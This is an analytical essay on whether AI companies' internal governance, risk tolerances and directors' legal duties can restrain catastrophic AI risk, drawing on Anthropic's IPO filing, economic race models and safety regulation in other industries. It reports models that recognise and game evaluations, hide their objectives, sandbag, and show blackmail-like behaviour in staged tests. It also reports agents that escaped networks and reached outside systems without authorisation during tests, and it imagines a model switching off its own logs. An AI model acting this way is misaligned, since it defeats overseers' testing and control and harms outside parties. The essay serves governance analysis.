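# Can a company's own governance be trusted to check risks it admits it cannot fully mitigate?

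## What have AI companies admitted, and who inside them is meant to respond?

Corporate governance is the people, bodies and rules that direct a company and hold its managers to account. It has become an AI safety issue because frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now say publicly that their technology could cause catastrophe and that their safeguards may not prevent it. In the United States, the decision to release such a model still rests mainly with the company that built it. Much therefore depends on the company's internal checks, meaning any person, body or rule meant to slow or stop the work on safety grounds.

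Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made one such statement on 26 October 2026, when it filed an S-1, the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages list "risk factors". SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and sold shares to the public in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages for its risk factors.

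### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's IPO filing includes a warning that advanced AI may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers build and run it without enough safeguards and oversight, particularly if people misuse or weaponise it or let it operate with a high degree of autonomy. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, the company presents this as a concern raised "both within our organization" and among outside researchers, regulators and others in the industry. Anthropic therefore doesn't quite assert in its own voice that its products might end humanity, only that informed people, including some of its own staff, think advanced AI might.

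The passages on testing matter more for governance, because every internal check depends on test results. Before a release, developers put a model into staged situations and record whether it deceives, resists shutdown or helps with something dangerous. A model that recognises the staging may behave well only during the test. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reported that Anthropic, in a September draft of the prospectus, called its models' possible awareness of evaluations "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". In the same draft, the company warned that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities in training, which may be discovered only after release and after a serious incident. In the October version, Anthropic admitted that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques,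 partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are (how far they pursue the goals their developers intend) "may decline as a result", as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

Anthropic also concedes that it may be unable to keep up with AI development. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Nolan reports that misbehaviour by models doing this work could undermine the safety research or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. Flaws that pass from one model to the next would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to the S-1 as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Progress could then go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Present systems are also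 becoming hard to monitor. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, highlights a warning that autonomous work may proceed too fast for human reviewers to follow.

Anthropic tells investors that it regularly makes judgement calls on whether a model is safe enough to release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It says it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will suffice or that it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict. Other developers may not adopt similar measures, which leaves risks that Anthropic's own approach may not fully mitigate. Commercial pressure also pushes towards release. In the September draft, Wang and Soni found that Anthropic describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as inherent to staying at the frontier.

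On 21 July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also admitted that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that the agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape their networks while looking for answers to a test. Anthropic similarly admits in its S-1 that four of its models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations, although the company found no evidence that they pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. These admissions carry more weight than a list of possible risks because a break-in has a victim and a date, and other people can investigate it.

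### What an admission in a securities filing proves

Securities law explains much of the S-1's tone. SEC rules require a company that offers shares to describe the material factors that make the investment risky. If the company leaves out a material fact that investors needed, buyers who lose money can sue under the Securities Act of 1933, and the company cannot use good faith as a defense. A needless warning does the company little harm, and its lawyers can cite the warning if the risk materializes, so they have much more reason to add warnings than to cut them. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also carries the usual notice that the SEC has not passed judgment on the accuracy or adequacy of the prospectus.

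Some readers discount the risk factors for this reason. Jay Ritter, who studies initial public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before they go public. Zvi Mowshowitz, who went through the S-1 in his newsletter thezvi, found such filings to be mostly repetitive boilerplate. But he thinks Anthropic played the danger down by mentioning existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, and by treating alignment problems as prosaic.

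Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan notes. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, has put the chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade above 10%. Risk factors in a prospectus customarily give no probabilities, so an investor who wanted to know how large Anthropic's leaders think the danger is would learn more from their public remarks than from the company's prospectus.

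Mills reads the same pages as unusually candid. Her comparison with other companies partly supports her. Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, against 15,600 for Meta. SpaceX seems a more useful comparison, because it faced the same law only months earlier and also owned a frontier developer, yet wrote less than half as many pages. Legal caution alone does not explain that gap. But length is a poor measure of candour. Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, used 50,400 words, although quantum computers are not usually considered an extinction risk.

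A less flattering explanation is that the warnings help sell the company. Anthropic courts business customers by stressing its care about safety, and Boston 25 News describes AI's combination of enormous risk and enormous potential as in some ways the company's main selling point. The warnings did not put investors off. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the expected range of $70 to $78, and raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). One fund manager told Krudy that the price was too high for him, citing doubts about Anthropic's defences against competitors and the size of its market.

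Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company has little to tell the rest of the public. This is almost inevitable in risk factors, which describe even a catastrophe in terms of its cost to shareholders. When Anthropic writes that its models may develop faster than its safety measures, it goes on to list regulatory intervention, damage to its reputation and adverse effects on its business. That list is not an estimate of the harm to everyone else.

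The companies' technical reports are a better check on the S-1 than other companies' prospectuses, because their writers have the opposite incentive. A risk report makes a developer's case that its models are safe enough to use, so any doubt it includes weakens that case. In one such report, Anthropic argues through numbered claims, one of which is that the model is unable to undermine the company's alignment assessment. The sections under that claim cover the model's awareness of evaluations, its capability for sabotage and the faithfulness of its stated reasoning. Another section examines whether "sandbagging", deliberate underperformance by the model, could have distorted the results. Anthropic thus raises the problem of test awareness with technical readers as well as investors, and fear of shareholders' lawsuits does not explain why it appears in the technical report.

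The technical reports are also more exact. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged growing uncertainty about the risks of autonomous AI in its August 2026 Risk Report, and said that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster but, it believed, not yet twice as fast. Later measurements could disprove the claim about speed, but hardly anything could disprove a statement that a risk "could adversely affect our business".

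American courts have let shareholders sue over risk factors that described something that had already happened as a mere possibility. A federal appeals court allowed such a claim against Alphabet, Google's parent company, in 2021. It therefore matters whether Anthropic's prospectus says a problem has occurred or only that it could, and accounts of the wording differ. Mills reports that Anthropic acknowledges that AI models, including its own, have exhibited behaviour resembling blackmail. IBTimes UK presents the same passage as a concern about future systems. Mills's reading fits the record better, because Anthropic published results of that kind from staged tests in 2025.

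A majority of a company's directors must sign a registration statement such as an S-1, and after 26 October 2026 no one on Anthropic's board could plausibly claim not to know that its tests might mislead or that its models might outpace its safeguards. That knowledge bears on the directors' legal duties. The S-1 does not establish how probable a catastrophe is, and its warnings do not oblige the company to act on them. David Hsu of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety, which he called "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences".

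### Residual risk, and the people who have to deal with it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a company has applied all its safeguards. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, adds a classifier (a second program that screens the model's inputs and outputs) and monitors accounts for suspicious use. Some dangerous requests may still get past all three. A company would normally estimate the residual risk by testing, but a developer whose models may recognise its tests knows that some risk remains without knowing how much.

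Companies often insure against risks they cannot fully mitigate. Anthropic warns that this may not work for a catastrophic AI incident, because the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover one. Any uninsured risk stays with the company and the public, and someone in the company has to decide whether to carry on.

It is not obvious who inside an AI company is meant to respond to the risks it admits. Shareholders own the company and elect its board of directors, but they do not run it, and their usual remedies against a bad decision are to vote directors out or sell their shares. Their votes have less power than usual at Anthropic. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the co-founders hold 50.1% of the ordinary votes and a trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic itself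 warns that voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers, according to Jarvis's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (2026).

The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive, approves the largest decisions and oversees the rest. Directors meet only periodically, and most of what they know about a model comes from the managers they oversee. A board can have a committee of a few directors follow one subject more closely. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is one example, and it can hold back a model's release.

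Between board meetings, the chief executive runs the company, deciding when models launch and how much money and computing power safety work receives. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. The same people can both manage a company and oversee it. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board, and Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs it.

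The safety team, further down the company, tests models and builds safeguards. Its members are likely to see a danger first but have little formal power to act on it. They report to managers who want the launch to happen, and they may own shares themselves. Internal audit is a separate function that tests the company's risk controls and reports to the board, not to the managers who run them. An auditor would check whether the safety team ran the tests that company policy requires and whether anyone acted on the results, but would not normally judge whether a model is dangerous.

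Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, a stated public purpose, and the interests of those materially affected by its conduct. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, but the duty to balance these interests does not require directors to put safety first.

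On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe, and that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). This is a chief executive's promise about his own conduct, and whether anyone could hold him to it depends on the other people and bodies in the company.

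### Four tests of an internal check

To judge whether a check can restrain a company, it helps to ask whether the people running it learn of the danger, have the power to stop the work, are independent of those who gain from continuing, and apply a rule fixed in advance.

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on a Tuesday. On Monday afternoon, the three directors on the board's safety committee learn that the model failed a test because in 4 of 50 runs it switched off the software that logs its actions. Managers had known the result for nine days, but no procedure required them to pass it on. The committee found out only by luck, when an engineer phoned one of its members.

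Under its charter, the committee may advise the chief executive to delay the launch, but he may ignore the advice. Even if it had a veto, two of its three directors would lose money by using it, because one runs a firm that sells the company computing power and the other has most of her savings in the company's shares. The company's safety policy requires only that managers take test results into account, so the committee spends Monday evening arguing about whether 4 in 50 is a lot, with customers already waiting. There would be much less to argue about if the policy had stated a year earlier that a model which disables its logs in any run does not launch until engineers have fixed the fault and repeated the test.

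A check needs all four properties. Directors can't use a veto if they never hear of the failed test, and hearing of it does little good if they can only give advice. Anthropic's admissions are most relevant to whether the people responsible for a check learn of the danger. If the invented model had detected that it was being tested, it might have left the logging software on for all 50 runs. The engineer would then have had nothing to report, and even a fully independent committee with a veto and a strict rule would have approved the launch.

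## Who decides how much remaining risk is acceptable?

In nuclear power, aviation and chemicals, a public authority limits how much risk an operator may leave in place. AI developers mostly set their own limits. This matters because even a company that judges its own interests correctly will accept more risk than the public should, since it could never pay for the damage in the worst outcomes.

### A company cannot lose more than it owns

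Lawyers call someone "judgment proof" if he cannot pay the damages a court awards against him. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this changes behaviour. A person with $30,000 treats an accident that would cost others $100,000 as if it would cost them only $30,000, because he cannot lose more than he has. Shavell's corporate example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which may decide to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage because the utility would pay for only a small part of that damage.

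Let *x* be the cost of the care a firm takes, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, *L* the harm an accident does, and *y* the firm's assets. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. A firm that maximises its expected wealth minimises *x + p(x)y* instead, so if *y* is smaller than *L*, it takes too little care. It also takes up some activities that it should leave alone, because it goes ahead whenever the benefit exceeds *x + p(x)y*, although society gains only if the benefit exceeds *x + p(x)L*.

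Suppose an AI developer is worth $1.5 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth when it sold its shares. Releasing a model early would gain it $50 billion but add a 0.1% chance of a disaster that would wipe out the company and cost the world $100 trillion, roughly a year of global output. The company's expected loss (the probability multiplied by the size of the loss) is 0.1% of $1.5 trillion, or $1.5 billion, which leaves it $48.5 billion ahead. Society's expected loss is $100 billion, twice what the company gains. On these figures, the company would favour release until the chance of disaster reached 3.3%, while the public ought to object to anything above 0.05%.

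The same gap distorts spending on safety. Suppose $1 billion of extra testing would halve the chance of disaster. It would spare society $50 billion of expected harm but save the company only $750 million, so the company skips it. Shavell found that liability works better under a negligence rule, which frees a firm from paying anything if it took proper care. Testing would then be worth the money because it would remove the company's entire expected loss of $1.5 billion. If the testing cost $2 billion, the company would skip it even under that rule. Courts also have to know what proper care is, which nobody has settled for frontier AI.

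The remedies Shavell considers include compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, shareholder liability, prison for managers and direct safety regulation. Insurers may not be able to cover an AI catastrophe. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) warns that asset requirements may shut out firms that ought to be allowed to operate. A $100 trillion requirement would shut out every company. Safety regulation doesn't depend on anyone's ability to pay damages, but it works only as well as the regulator understands the danger.

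### If rivals will release anyway

Competition changes this calculation. Suppose a rival is about to release a similar model with the same 0.1% chance of disaster, and that a second such model would add only 0.02 percentage points. Society's expected loss from the company's own release falls to $20 billion, against a gain of $50 billion, so even a developer that counted all of the public harm would now release. The rival can reason the same way. If both release, they gain $100 billion between them and impose $120 billion of expected harm, so the world would have been better off if neither had. Each would hold back if it trusted the other to do so. A developer's belief that others will release anyway therefore strongly affects its decision, and if it releases because of that belief, it makes the others more likely to release too.

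*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c − s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the teams don't mind which of them succeeds, and when it is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

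Suppose no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/μ*, and with enmity *e*, winning is worth *se* more to it than seeing a rival win. But it wins one time in *n*, and when it does, the chance of disaster is *ε* higher. These effects balance at *s = μ/(en)*, a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, both choose total safety and the risk disappears.

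More information makes disaster more likely, which surprised the researchers. If the two fully hostile teams each know their own capability, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds, and it is also two thirds if they know each other's as well. In that case the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead, because it only needs to take risks when the other team is close behind. AI developers publish benchmark scores with nearly every release, so they are probably closer to full information than to none.

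Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for real companies, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also has a single finishing line, whereas real developers release one AI system after another and can learn from small accidents. The model still shows how careful people can end up taking risks that none of them would take alone.

### Founders, reputation and the cost of delay

The race model assumes that every team loses everything in a disaster, and the teams still cut safety. This weakens the objection that an AI company's leaders will be careful because a global catastrophe would kill them along with everyone else. In the very worst outcomes, they do have more to lose than their shares, unlike the owners of a utility who live far from its reactor. But an AI-assisted epidemic that killed a million people might well spare the founders.

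Sharing a risk also doesn't by itself give a person the right to impose it on others. A founder might sensibly accept a 0.1% chance of death in return for a vast fortune and a place in history. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, sets that same chance, 1 in 1,000 a year, as the highest risk of death that workers should normally bear. The limit is 1 in 10,000 a year for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them.

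Reputation also restrains companies, especially one that markets itself to businesses as the careful developer. But a company's reputation is part of its market value, so the $1.5 trillion in the example already includes it. Concern for its reputation gives a developer a strong reason to avoid a hacking scandal that would cost it $20 billion, but no more reason to avoid a disaster that would destroy both the company and half a continent than one that would destroy only the company.

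The best reply to Shavell's argument is that delaying a release can also deprive the public of benefits. A new model may speed up medical research or make people more productive, and the developer captures only part of that value. If early release brought the public $80 billion of benefits on top of the company's $50 billion, the total of $130 billion would exceed the $100 billion of expected harm, and the company's decision to release would be right for society as a whole. So Shavell's argument doesn't prove that developers always release too early. It does give a reason not to let the company do the calculation alone, since the company leaves out most of the harm and some of the benefit.

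### Where a public authority sets the limit

British safety law limits how much risk an operator can choose to accept. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sorts industrial risks into three regions. It regards a risk in the top region as unacceptable whatever the benefits, and would rule out the activity in all but exceptional cases. In the middle region, an operator may carry on only if it has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In the bottom region, where a person's chance of death is below about one in a million a year, HSE usually asks the operator to do little more.

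The Court of Appeal defined "reasonably practicable" in 1949, in a case against the National Coal Board that HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* still quotes. The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may refuse a precaution only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The invented developer would have to pay for testing that cost $1 billion and removed $50 billion of expected harm. Because this rule favours safety, the developer would probably still have to pay if the testing cost slightly more than the harm it removed.

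HSE first proposed the limit of 1 in 1,000 for workers in its work on nuclear power stations, and says that the limits reflect international agreements. It also treats it as intolerable if a single industrial site has a chance of more than 1 in 5,000 a year of killing 50 or more people at once. HSE based that criterion on the risk accepted at a group of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and after improvements ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. The figure therefore came from a political judgement, made in public by people who answered to voters. The 0.1% in the invented example is five times as high, and it applies to a single release and a far worse disaster.

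The operator still does most of the estimating. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* tells the regulator's staff what to expect when a company claims to have met the ALARP standard. If the risk at a major chemical site falls in the top region, no such claim can succeed, and HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* requires the company to reduce the risk "almost irrespective of cost". HSE warns that numerical estimates can mislead on their own. HSE's limits rarely decide a case, because most industries do much better than the limits require and most sites comply by following established good practice.

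The United States took longer to set a figure for nuclear power. For two decades its regulators licensed reactors without saying how safe was safe enough. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, two official inquiries urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to spell out its objectives. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, describes what followed. In 1980 an expert advisory committee drew up trial goals that gave slightly more weight to one accident with many deaths than to many accidents with one or two deaths each. The commission tried out a version for two years and adopted its final policy in 1986.

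Under that policy, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death, and no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying of cancer. Accidents of all kinds killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year at the time, so the first limit is about 1 in 2 million a year. Risks this small are hard to check, so the NRC also uses a benchmark for the reactor itself, which is that the chance of serious core damage should be below 1 in 10,000 a year.

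Plant owners estimate that chance through probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a loss of power, and estimate how often each occurs. They multiply that frequency by the chance that each successive safeguard fails, then add up the results for all the sequences that end with a damaged core. If the power fails once in ten years, the backup generators fail to start one time in a hundred, and the crew then fails to restore cooling one time in twenty, that sequence contributes 1 in 20,000 a year, which is half the allowance.

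The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the NRC made owners calculate their plants' risks without setting minimum standards for the calculations, and that the results were too optimistic. The NRC has since endorsed an industry standard for risk assessments, but it has never required each plant to meet the health goals. In 1990 it found that the plants it had sampled seemed to do better than the goals required, but it thought the uncertainties were too large for licensing decisions. It uses the goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough, and plants must obey those regulations.

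Aviation has the most demanding figure. American and European regulators require that any catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion for each flight hour. They based this figure on past accidents, which had happened about once in a million flight hours when counting only serious ones. Roughly a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems. The regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one in ten million flight hours for all such faults together. They then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them.

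Manufacturers cannot test-fly an aircraft for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Instead, they estimate the risk by combining measured failure rates for valves, sensors and computers, and the regulator reviews the analysis. In case the estimate is wrong, the rules also forbid any design in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer believes that failure to be.

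### What "low" means when developers rate themselves

AI developers usually describe the risk from their own models in words rather than numbers. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "low" risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, on a scale it had written itself. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the danger that its models might sabotage its work, and judged the risk very low but not negligible. The arguments behind such a rating can be long and careful, but an outsider can't tell whether "very low" means one in a hundred or one in a million. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses "very low" for a one-in-a-million chance of death per year.

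The companies' safety frameworks don't specify how much risk is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 criteria taken largely from other dangerous industries. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. The frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Several companies also judged their risk relative to that of competitors, which would allow the whole industry to lower its standards together, much as the teams do in the race model.

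The scores reflect a particular view of good practice, since the criteria come from an earlier proposal whose lead author also worked on this study. The researchers scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and some companies have rewritten their frameworks since. Strict scoring can't easily explain the finding on risk tolerance, though, because a reader can check whether a framework contains a number.

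Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that states no risk tolerance still has one, implicit in its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can't examine it. A written figure would also expose any later attempt to relax it. Without one, the invented developer could release its model at a 0.1% chance of disaster and call the risk low, then do the same a year later at 1%, and outsiders wouldn't know that its tolerance had changed.

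### Can there be a number without accident statistics?

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe from which anyone could calculate a rate, as airlines can from crashes, so developers have a reasonable excuse for avoiding numbers. But nuclear regulators had few accidents to count either, and until 1975 they had no method for quantifying a reactor's safety. The method they adopted uses failure rates for pumps, valves and generators, and a good account of how those failures combine, so it doesn't require a record of meltdowns.

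An AI developer can measure how often a classifier misses a dangerous request, but that rate may not hold, because people trying to get past the classifier will change their methods once they learn what it blocks. Safeguards may also fail together. If a model can deceive one monitor, it may be able to deceive another trained the same way, so multiplying their failure rates could make the system look much safer than it is.

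The NRC left sabotage out of its 1983 nuclear safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. A model that hides its objectives, as Anthropic fears its own may, is more like a saboteur than a faulty part. A developer following this precedent might put a number on the risk of accidents, and perhaps of some kinds of misuse, but would have to deal with a deceptive model in some other way.

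Running more tests can't fill the gap on its own. If a model misbehaves in none of *N* independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*N*. Fifty clean runs therefore rule out only rates above roughly 6%, and showing a rate below one in a million would take three million clean runs. A developer could run that many automated tests far more cheaply than an airline could fly the hours. But the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use, and Anthropic has told investors it can't be sure of that.

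In the absence of measurements, MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 categories of AI risk. Stern Strategy Group, a speakers' agency that represents Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, reported in August 2026 that the experts saw more than a 1-in-10 chance of catastrophe in 18 of the categories under business as usual, and in five even with realistic safeguards. Thompson said the nuclear power and aviation industries would consider such a risk unacceptable. The study defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or harm on a similar scale. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so many of these catastrophes would be far less severe than human extinction.

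Experts also disagree widely about how large the risk is. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38%. These estimates differ by a factor of about eight, which is too much for the kind of safety calculation engineers use to design a bridge.

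The limits in other fields are so strict, though, that even a large error in a risk estimate may not matter. A 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, which is close to the figure from Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, gives each person about a 1% chance of death a year if spread evenly. That is a hundred times HSE's limit for the public. If the estimate were ten times too high, the risk would still be ten times the limit. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, spread over the rest of the century, comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within the limit but fifty times what HSE calls very low. These estimates are for the whole industry, and a limit for one company would have to be lower.

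Stelling and colleagues want developers to state a tolerance as a probability and a severity, then turn it into pairs of measurable conditions. If a model reaches a certain level of danger in testing, its safeguards must reach a matching level of strength, and if they can't, the company pauses. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a more cautious version in 2024. They would use numerical risk limits to help choose capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards), but base most decisions on the thresholds because risk estimates are still too unreliable. The NRC has much the same arrangement with its safety goals and regulations.

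Another HSE test needs no estimate of probability. It places an activity in the unacceptable region if the risks are so high and so hard to control that nobody can find measures "one could feel confident would work in practice". Britain banned the manufacture of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises easily, on those grounds in 1967. HSE also does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence of safety, and it demands stricter measures as uncertainty grows. A regulator that took this approach would count a developer's doubts about its own tests against the release, whereas a developer that rates itself can record the same doubts and still conclude that the risk is low.

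So far, lawmakers have let companies decide how much risk is acceptable. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models has each developer define its own criteria for acceptable risk. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them for breaking it, but doesn't limit how much risk the framework may allow. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and the invented developer would gain 50,000 times that by releasing early.

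## What does the law require of a board that knows of a danger?

Nearly all the leading American AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware's courts set the standard for the directors who decide how much risk these companies accept. Those directors owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit. A Delaware company's charter may exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, so shareholders who want money from directors usually have to prove bad faith.

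### How the oversight duty developed

The oversight duty began with Caremark International, a healthcare company that prosecutors accused of paying doctors to refer patients to it. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent the crime. In 1996 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, approved a settlement that gave the shareholders no money, because the judge thought their case was weak. But he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure reports of lawbreaking reach them. He set a high bar for liability, "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight" (quoted in Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, 2026).

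*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the directors. AmSouth had a compliance department, trained its staff and sent the board regular reports, and the employees' failure to use this system did not by itself make the directors liable. Under the test the court set, which still applies, claimants must show either that the directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or that they set one up and then consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, the directors must have known that they weren't doing their job, which is why the court treats the failure as disloyalty.

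For years almost nobody could meet that test. In 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries infected customers with listeria, killing three. Blue Bell recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). A shareholder, Jack Marchand, obtained the board's records and found no sign that the directors had a system for monitoring food safety. The board had no food safety committee (Mundiya, Eaton and colleagues, 2019, *Delaware Supreme Court Decision in Marchand Potentially Impacts Caremark Standard*). The Texas Lawbook reports that warnings had appeared as early as 2009 and that the board held almost no formal discussion of them.

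The Court of Chancery dismissed Marchand's claim because it thought he had shown ineffective oversight, not a complete lack of it. The Supreme Court reversed the dismissal. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors needed their own way of monitoring it. Blue Bell had followed some food regulations and its managers dealt with inspectors, but the court held that this didn't show the board itself had tried to oversee safety.

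*Marchand* went to trial in February 2026 and was the first oversight claim to complete one. Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026) reports the former chief executive's testimony that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports. The judge had not ruled by early April, when Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, although some of their testimony had surprised the court.

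Boeing's shareholders relied on *Marchand* after two 737 MAX airliners crashed. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let them proceed under both parts of the *Stone* test (The D&O Diary, *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion*, 2021). She found they had alleged in enough detail that the board had no system for overseeing safety before the first crash, and that it ignored the warning from that crash until the second, five months later. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing. The company also created a board committee on aerospace safety and stopped letting one person serve as both chief executive and chair.

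In 2023 the Court of Chancery extended the duty to officers, the senior managers of a company. Shareholders of McDonald's had accused its head of human resources of sexual harassment and of ignoring signs that harassment was widespread. The court held that officers must make a good-faith effort to gather information within their own area and report serious warnings to the board. A claimant must still prove bad faith, and the court later dismissed the McDonald's case because the directors had tried to improve the workplace. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* applies this rule to AI. A chief technology officer might be liable if an internal report showed that a self-modifying system had begun erasing its logs and he did not tell the board's risk committee.

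### Why most claims fail

A shareholder who brings an oversight claim sues on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. Since the board normally controls the company's lawsuits, the shareholder must first show that at least half the directors can't judge the claim impartially, usually because they would probably be liable themselves. He has to do this with specific facts, before he can question witnesses or demand internal emails through the court.

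Those facts usually come from company records, which Delaware lets shareholders inspect if they have a proper purpose. In March 2025 the state narrowed this right mostly to formal documents, such as board minutes and the papers that directors received, generally from the previous three years. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) describes the change as a direct response to the growing number of oversight claims and to some well-known companies leaving the state. Marchand might still have succeeded under the new rules, because his case relied on minutes that hardly mentioned food safety. The change does more harm to a shareholder who suspects that directors learned of a danger informally. The invented company's safety committee heard of a failed test by telephone, so the board papers might not mention the call.

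Whether the claim succeeds also depends on the kind of risk. Citigroup lost billions of dollars on securities backed by risky mortgages in the 2007–08 financial crisis, and shareholders said the directors had ignored public signs that the housing market was collapsing. The Court of Chancery rejected the oversight claim in 2009 because those signs pointed to bad investments rather than lawbreaking, and because it doubted that judges could tell in hindsight which risks had been sensible. Under the business judgment rule, courts leave such decisions to directors who are informed, act in good faith and have no personal interest in the outcome. The same distinction between business risk and lawbreaking helped defeat a claim by shareholders of SolarWinds, a software company whose products hackers used to enter thousands of customers' networks.

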